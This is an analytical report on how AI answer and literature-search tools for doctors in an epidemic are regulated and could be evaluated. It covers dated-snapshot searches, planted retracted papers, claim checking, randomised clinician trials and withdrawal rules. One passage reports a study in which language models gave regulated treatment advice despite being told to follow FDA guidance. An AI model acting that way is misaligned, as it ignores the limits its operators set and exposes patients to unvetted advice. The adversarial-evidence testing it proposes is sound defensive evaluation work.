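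The WHO recommends that governments assign a regulator to assess and approve models intended for health care, as far as their resources permit. It also recommends independent audits, after release, of models in large-scale use. These recommendations cover models and their effects in general, and set no standard for how many relevant studies a literature tool must find or how it should treat preprints and retractions. A health ministry choosing such a tool during an outbreak would have to set its own standards.

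### Is a written answer a search result or advice?

One view is that an answer tool, like a library, helps doctors find and understand published papers, and the doctor remains responsible for the decision. If every update needed approval, the tool could also fall behind the literature when doctors needed it most.

US law partly supports this view, because Congress included peer-reviewed studies and clinical guidelines in the information that software may analyse without being classed as a device. Business groups and the FDA's recent leadership have also argued for light regulation more generally. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Commissioner Makary presented the January guidance as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of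 Commerce asks the agency not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. Neither Makary nor the Chamber was discussing literature search specifically.

Several researchers hold that a written answer works as advice whatever its maker calls it. *New regulatory thinking is needed* argues that a product with a specific medical claim is a device if its algorithm gives disease-related advice relevant to diagnosis or treatment. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested two language models that were popular at the time. Both readily produced the kind of decision support that the FDA regulates, even when the researchers told them to follow FDA guidance. A company's statement of intended use may therefore not accurately describe what its tool does.

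*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* (2026) argues that generative models fail the FDA's independent-review condition, partly because a doctor can't inspect the calculation that produced an answer, and any explanation the model writes afterwards is just more output. This reasoning seems too strict, since a doctor who reads a cited trial can judge a treatment without knowing how the software found the trial. The paper's other objection, that a real citation may not support the claim it is attached to, is more serious. The CORA experiment suggests that such citations can mislead even doctors who read them.

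The library comparison fits a ranked list much better than a written answer. Someone who sees a list knows they still have to read the papers, but a written answer can tell a doctor which drug to give, which a library does not do. The comparison becomes weaker as answer tools move into hospital software. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, reports that OpenEvidence is offering hospitals free integration with their patient record systems, and describes the product as clinical decision support.

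According to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, health care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. That would not cover a tool that the law does not treat as a device.

The FDA opened a consultation on generative AI devices on 18 August 2026. Its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, is not guidance and changes no policy. It proposes judging risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting on its own, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Software that answers a question about Ebola treatment would rank low on the first measure because it only provides information, but relying on a wrong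 answer could have serious consequences. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if companies monitored their products closely afterwards. That approach would suit a tool that has to change during an epidemic.

The FDA's discussion paper does not settle which generative AI functions are medical devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out, and formal policy could take several years. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

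## An evaluation that would justify clinical use

A company can sell an answer tool that meets the FDA's four conditions without first showing that the tool leads doctors to better decisions. A five-stage test could show whether it does. The stages that need the fewest resources come first, so a tool that fails early never takes up clinicians' time. Researchers have already used most of the methods separately, but the combination and the pass marks are proposals.

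| Stage | Failure it catches | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search dated snapshots | Important studies are missing or rank below weak ones | Published method, but mostly scored for relevance |
| 2. Plant known problems | The tool uses retracted, outdated or wrong-virus papers without a warning | Published in parts; the full set is a proposal |
| 3. Check every sentence | The sources don't support a claim, or the answer omits a vital fact | Published method |
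| 4. Randomise clinicians | Answers look sound but lead to worse decisions | Published for diagnosis; a proposal for epidemic literature |
| 5. Monitor use | Errors appear only after release | The WHO recommends audits; the withdrawal rule is a proposal |

### Searching the literature as it stood on one day

A dated snapshot is a copy of the literature as it stood on a particular day. The tester lets the tool search only that copy, then compares the result with what an expert could have found that day. The version of the TREC-COVID data that Roberts and colleagues call Chronological suits this test because it keeps the rounds separate. *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes a project that tests search systems over time, calls TREC-COVID the only earlier academic search collection that allows such testing to some extent.

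The right result for one question can change within weeks, as it did for dexamethasone:

| Snapshot | Best evidence available | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 June 2020 | Small studies only | Any written answer reports that nobody knows yet |
| 23 June 2020 | RECOVERY preprint | The preprint comes first, with a label |
| 18 July 2020 | RECOVERY journal article | The journal version replaces the preprint |

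A tester who scored the first snapshot with today's knowledge would penalise the tool for missing a trial that nobody had published yet. The tester could also give the tool undeserved credit. A current language model was trained on text about dexamethasone, so it could recommend the drug from the 15 June snapshot even though the snapshot contains no good evidence for it. A proposed check is to run each question again with search switched off. If the answer is the same both times, the question is a poor test of the search.

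To list the studies a tool should find, the tester can take a later systematic review and keep only the included studies that were public on the snapshot date. Adam notes that researchers can evaluate automated searches only retrospectively, against studies they already know. A new epidemic has no finished review, so a librarian and several tools would have to search separately, and experts would judge everything any of them found.

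The questions should also be narrow. TREC-COVID's assessors labelled 765 papers fully relevant to a topic on the inflammatory response to COVID-19, and Roberts and colleagues recommend using more fine-grained topics next time. A question such as "Does dexamethasone reduce deaths in patients on ventilators?" has few enough relevant papers for experts to grade them all.

### Scoring by evidential value

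Suppose a search returns a large randomised trial, a cohort study (which follows patients without assigning their treatment) and a retracted paper, all about the question. A relevance test gives all three the same gain, so any order earns a perfect nDCG of 1. Now let the gain depend on evidential value: 3 for the trial, 1 for the cohort study and 0 for the retracted paper. With the usual discounts of 1, 0.631 and 0.5 for the first three places, the best order scores

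3 × 1 + 1 × 0.631 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.631

and the reverse order scores

0 × 1 + 1 × 0.631 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.131

The reverse order's nDCG is 2.131 / 3.631, or 0.59.

| Order of results | nDCG by topic | nDCG by evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, cohort, retracted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trial, retracted, cohort | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Cohort, trial, retracted | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cohort, retracted, trial | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Retracted, trial, cohort | 1.00 | 0.66 |
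| Retracted, cohort, trial | 1.00 | 0.59 |

TREC's organisers scored searches about cancer treatments in much this way in 2020. They told participants to rank strong evidence above weaker evidence, whether it was for or against the treatment. Assessors judged relevance, then graded the relevant papers on a five-point scale with criteria written for each topic. For one topic, the top grade required a meta-analysis, or a randomised trial of a single drug with more than 200 patients.

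Systems ranked differently on relevance than on evidence quality. *State-of-the-Art Evidence Retriever for Precision Medicine* (Jin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes PM-Search, which came first on evidence quality with an nDCG of 0.48, against 0.42 for the next team. On relevance it scored 0.44, barely above the median of 0.43 and well below the best score of 0.53. A hospital that chose by relevance would have passed over the best system for finding strong evidence. Jin and colleagues also found that a paper's keyword score correlated with its relevance at 0.39 but with its evidence grade at less than 0.1.

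Evidence grades are harder to agree on than relevance labels. The grades from PM-Search's own medical expert correlated with the official ones at only about 0.3. The official assessors gave top marks to one meta-analysis of a cancer drug's effect on blood pressure, but the PM-Search team considered the paper unimportant because it concerned a side effect. An epidemic test would therefore need written criteria for each question and two graders for each paper.

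A gain of 0 also treats a retracted paper as merely useless, when a doctor who believes it may harm a patient. In the table, a list with the retracted paper in third place scores 1.00, the same as it would without that paper. In *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and Smucker avoid this problem by scoring each system twice, once for how closely its results match an ideal list of helpful web pages and once for how closely they match a list of harmful ones. Plain keyword search scored 0.122 for helpful pages and 0.144 for harmful ones. A system that re-ranked the results with a language model raised the helpful score to 0.195 but also raised the harmful score to 0.153, an increase that a single relevance score could have hidden.

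### Planting known problems

Ordinary questions rarely reveal how a tool handles retracted papers. *Dead Science Walking* estimates that a system citing broadly from the medical literature would often score about 0.998 out of 1 on the paper's retraction measure because retractions are rare. The tester has to choose questions that are likely to return a flawed paper, or add one to a private copy of the index. Nobody should add false papers to a public database for this purpose.

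The planted set should include at least three kinds of problem:

- **Retracted papers:** the tool should leave them out or give a clear warning in the answer itself.
- **Superseded preprints:** it should use the latest version and report any important change.
- **Studies of a related virus:** it should name the virus and must not present the result as direct evidence.

Each planted paper needs a sound paper on the same subject as a control, because otherwise a tool that attached a warning to every paper would pass. Thelwall used such controls in his 2026 test of three offline models. The models made only 55 false claims of retraction about 34,070 sound articles when they had the full text, and 28 when they had only the title and abstract.

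The effect of a flawed paper also depends on the other papers the model is given. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which language models answered health questions using different mixtures of helpful and harmful documents. Deliberately misleading documents made the answers much worse, but the models could still answer well when helpful evidence was also present. The tester should therefore plant the withdrawn ivermectin trial both among sound trials and alone, since early in an epidemic there may be no sound trial to correct it.

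Amirshahi and colleagues also found that models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, possibly because of how developers had trained them. A test that used only famous COVID-19 retractions could therefore make a tool look safer than it would be with a new disease. Some questions in their experiment were worded to assume the wrong answer. "How well does Ervebo protect against Bundibugyo virus?" is a harder test than "Does it protect?" because it assumes the vaccine works, and a busy doctor might well phrase the question that way.

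Outdated papers need a separate check because nothing may be wrong with them except their age. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) describes an experiment on how old or inconsistent PubMed abstracts affect the accuracy of generated answers. For an epidemic, the tester could give the tool the WHO's advice on Ervebo from both May and November 2026 and see which it follows. The tester should also record how many days pass between a real retraction and the tool's first warning. This measurement is a proposal, but it needs only a daily query.

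### Checking every sentence

To check a written answer, reviewers split it into separate claims and compare each with the passage it cites. They need to check more than whether the passage mentions the same drug. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim in its scoring criteria to a record of the source's version, the exact span of text, the patients concerned and the certainty of the evidence. With such a record, a reviewer can see that a claim about Bundibugyo virus relies on data from patients with Zaire virus. The benchmark also sorts its sources into three tiers, but its developers acknowledge that the tiers are not a validated grading system.

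An evaluation that checks only what an answer contains will miss its omissions. The experts in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) therefore judged the search, the choice of evidence and the written response separately, and labelled 30,800 retrieved passages. The passages covered only 33% of the statements a correct answer had to contain. Coverage fell by nearly another 10% when the models chose which passages to use.

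Suppose a good answer about a drug must report four facts: it reduces deaths in patients on ventilators, it does not help patients who need no oxygen, the main trial is a preprint, and nobody has tested it in children. A tool writes eight sentences about the first fact, all of them supported. It scores 8 out of 8 for support but 1 out of 4 for coverage, and a doctor who relies on its answer might give the drug to the wrong patients. A tool should pass only if both scores are high, and reviewers should count dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose, separately.

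Two people should check each claim, because software can't yet judge reliably whether a source supports it.

### Randomising clinicians

NIST's *Overview* of the 2021 Health Misinformation Track describes the organisers' attempts to develop search measures that predict how good people's decisions will be. Until somebody establishes such a measure for doctors in an epidemic, a good score in the earlier stages can't replace a test of their decisions.

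The tester would randomly assign clinicians to use either the tool or their usual sources, and give everyone the same written cases and time limit. A panel that did not know who had used the tool would then grade the decisions against the evidence available on the date of each case. The trials in Vermont and Pakistan already used random assignment and time limits.

Some cases should include a misleading answer that the tool actually gave in an earlier stage. Others should have no known answer, so that the right decision is to wait, enrol the patient in a trial or ask a specialist. The cases must also be unfamiliar, because every doctor now knows about dexamethasone. Testers could use current questions. A proposed alternative is to describe an invented disease with its own small literature, which no model can have been trained on.

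The average result depends on how many misleading answers the tester includes. Suppose the tool raises the share of correct decisions by 8 points when its answer is sound and lowers it by 20 points when its answer is misleading. For a share e of misleading answers,

change in correct decisions = 8 × (1 − e) − 20 × e

| Share of misleading answers | Change in correct decisions |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in ordinary use | +6.6 points |
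| 30%, as might happen in a new epidemic | −0.4 points |
| 50%, as in the test | −6.0 points |

The tester should therefore report the two effects separately, then weight them by the error rate from the earlier stages. These invented values show how a tool that helps with ordinary questions could be no help to doctors in an outbreak.

Such a trial need not be very large. Suppose 20% of decisions are wrong with the usual sources and 15% with the tool. Each group would need about 900 decisions, or 90 clinicians with ten cases each, for an 80% chance of detecting this difference. But decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar, and a correlation of 0.05 between them would raise the number to about 130 clinicians per group.

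### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once a tool is in use, the hospital or company should log each question and answer, with patients' details removed, along with the papers retrieved and cited and the versions of the model and index. If a journal retracts a paper, the company can use the log to find and warn the doctors who received an answer that relied on it. This kind of recall is a proposal, but it would have been useful when *The Lancet* retracted the hydroxychloroquine paper.

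Error reports from users are necessary, but users report only the errors they notice, so somebody also has to check a random sample of answers. Suppose reviewers check 100 answers a week and the hospital tolerates a serious error in 1% of answers. It could suspend the tool whenever a week's sample contains four or more serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, chance alone would trigger a suspension in fewer than 2% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate rose to 5%, the hospital would have a 74% chance of suspending the tool in the first week and a 93% chance by the end of the second.

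The hospital should set this rule before release, because it will be reluctant to withdraw a popular tool in the middle of an epidemic. It should also suspend the relevant function after one confirmed answer that could have killed a patient, without waiting for the weekly count. If it suspends written answers, it could leave the search on so that doctors can still get a list of papers.

### How many successes are enough

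A tool that finds every eligible study in a test may still miss studies in use. Suppose a test includes 59 known eligible studies and the tool finds them all. A tool with a true miss rate of 5% would have a 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of doing the same. The result therefore supports, with 95% confidence, only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 5%.

The general formula for n successes and no failures is

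highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n for large samples. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Successes, with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If only 6 of the 59 studies are randomised trials, the tool could still miss more than a third of trials. A tester who plants 20 problems of each kind can rule out a failure rate above 5% for the whole set but not for retractions alone. If the tool misses one study, the tester needs 93 studies instead of 59 to support the same 5% limit.

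The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but search failures often aren't. If 60 studies come from six questions, one badly worded query could lose ten of them. If failures on the same question have a correlation of 0.1, those 60 studies provide about as much information as 32 independent ones, and the limit rises from 5% to about 9%. A tester should add questions before adding studies per question.

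### Different uses need different evidence

A tool needs stronger evidence when fewer people stand between its errors and a patient. The requirements below are proposals:

| Use | Stages | Minimum result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting papers to read | Snapshots, planted problems, light monitoring | No failures on 59 planted problems |
| Screening for a review | The same, plus screening of labelled records and a check of discarded ones | No misses among 299 eligible records, or one among about 470 |
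| Writing a bedside answer | All five | No dangerous errors in 299 answers, and better decisions in the randomised test |

A tool that suggests papers can miss some and still help, as long as the reader knows the list is incomplete. When a tool screens papers, nobody normally reads the records it discards, so the limit on missed papers is 1%, as it is for Cochrane's classifiers.

A bedside answer may affect a patient within minutes. Even after 299 answers without a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could still be almost 1%, which is far too high for a tool that answers millions of questions a month. The case for clinical use must therefore include monitoring.

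### A fair comparator

A fair evaluation compares the tool with whatever the reader would otherwise have used. For a systematic review, that is a librarian's search. For a doctor with an hour, it is PubMed or a reference work. A doctor with four minutes may not search at all, so a tool that does worse than a librarian could still improve on the doctor's memory.

The PubMed group should be able to use filters for study type, because a weak comparator can make any tool look good. *Supporting Evidence-Based Medicine by Finding Both Relevant and Significant Works* (2024) found that searching only the highest level of evidence raised nDCG by 0.08 to 0.11 on questions about cancer. But that filter kept only 14% of the collection, and early in an epidemic it might keep nothing.

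An evaluation of ranking should also match the collections, so that both systems search the same index on the same date. In *Avoiding misconceptions* (2024), Tay criticises studies that compare AI tools searching some 200 million records with databases less than half that size, then credit the ranking for differences that come from the collections. An evaluation of the product a doctor would use should let each system keep its own index, and the tester should describe the result as a comparison of whole products.

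The evaluation also should not assume that the librarian's list is complete. Suppose a librarian finds 90 eligible studies and a tool finds 85, with 80 in common. Measured against the librarian's list, the librarian's recall is 100% and the tool's is 89%. But the tool found five eligible studies that the librarian missed, so there are at least 95 and the librarian's recall is at most 95%.

### Why results lapse

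A test result applies to one model searching one index. *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci* (2026) explains that a search system tuned on one snapshot of a collection can become less reliable as new papers appear and terminology changes. It also looks for simple signs of change in a collection that could show when a system needs an update. In an epidemic, these might include a new name for the virus or a sudden rise in papers about a drug.

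An earlier paper on the same project, also called *LongEval at CLEF 2025* (2025), ranks systems by their scores and by the relative drop in those scores between two dates. For example, a fall in nDCG from 0.80 to 0.60 is a 25% drop. Testers should report both figures, because the systems with the best scores in LongEval were not necessarily the most stable.

When a company changes the model, it should repeat the snapshot searches, planted checks and sentence checks. A fixed set of perhaps 60 questions, run each week, may be enough when only the index changes. If six answers get worse and none improves, someone should investigate, because the probability of a result that one-sided by chance is about 3%. Tay notes that some tools return different results for the same query, so the tester should run every question several times before attributing a change to an update.

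The randomised test is too slow to repeat for every update. Its finding about how doctors respond to good and bad answers should remain useful after an update if the display and style of the answers stay the same and the earlier stages show no rise in errors. This is a judgement, not an established rule. A new model that writes more persuasively would need a new randomised test, because it could make doctors trust its mistakes more.

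### Testing when there is no time

Most of the work in the five stages of testing does not depend on the new disease and can be finished before an outbreak. This partly answers an objection developers could raise, that doctors in an epidemic can't wait for five stages and will use something in the meantime, perhaps a general chatbot that nobody has tested.

Health agencies could keep dated snapshots, a library of planted problems and an approved trial protocol ready. AgentSLR already provides part of the material. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* describes a public dataset that includes screening labels, along with 3,808 disease parameters, 687 transmission models and 189 outbreaks extracted by experts. Developers could tune a tool on some of the dataset's pathogens and test it on another to imitate the arrival of an unfamiliar disease.

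The agencies would also need a paid panel of assessors on standby, because they could not count on finding volunteers as TREC-COVID did. Judging quality also takes longer than judging relevance. The assessors in the 2021 Health Misinformation Track, who judged credibility as well as relevance, had time to finish only 35 of the 50 topics.

When an outbreak starts, the snapshot test can still be quick. TREC-COVID ran a round every few weeks, and teams had eight days to submit their results in the first one. Suppose a smaller test has 20 questions with 100 papers each. At the judging speed TREC-COVID assumed, two assessors per paper would need 80 hours in total to judge relevance. If 400 papers are relevant and each assessor takes five minutes per paper to grade the evidence, that adds 67 hours. Five people could finish both tasks in a week.

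The planted problems and sentence checks could run in the same week, using new questions about the disease. The randomised test would take longer, mainly because of recruitment, but the comparison by Feng and colleagues shows that 149 doctors can evaluate answers within weeks if the organisers already have a way to reach them.

Waiting to release a tool that works also does harm. Suppose doctors would use a tool for 1,000 decisions a day. If it works, they get 50 more of those decisions right each day, and if it misleads them, they get 20 more wrong. A randomised test would correctly show which is happening in three weeks, but without it nobody would notice any harm for six months. The agency could release the tool at once, wait for the test, or give it to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and compare them with the rest.

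| Policy | Good decisions forgone if the tool helps | Wrong decisions added if it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone at once | 0 | 3,600 |
| Release to a random half for three weeks | 525 | 210 |
| Wait three weeks | 1,050 | 0 |

With these invented values, releasing the tool to half the hospitals gives the smallest expected loss if the chance that it does harm is between about 13% and 71%. Immediate release is better below that range, and waiting is better above it. The quick stages are worth completing even in an emergency because they help the agency judge where the chance of harm falls. During these stages, doctors could use the tool to find papers to read, with written answers switched off.
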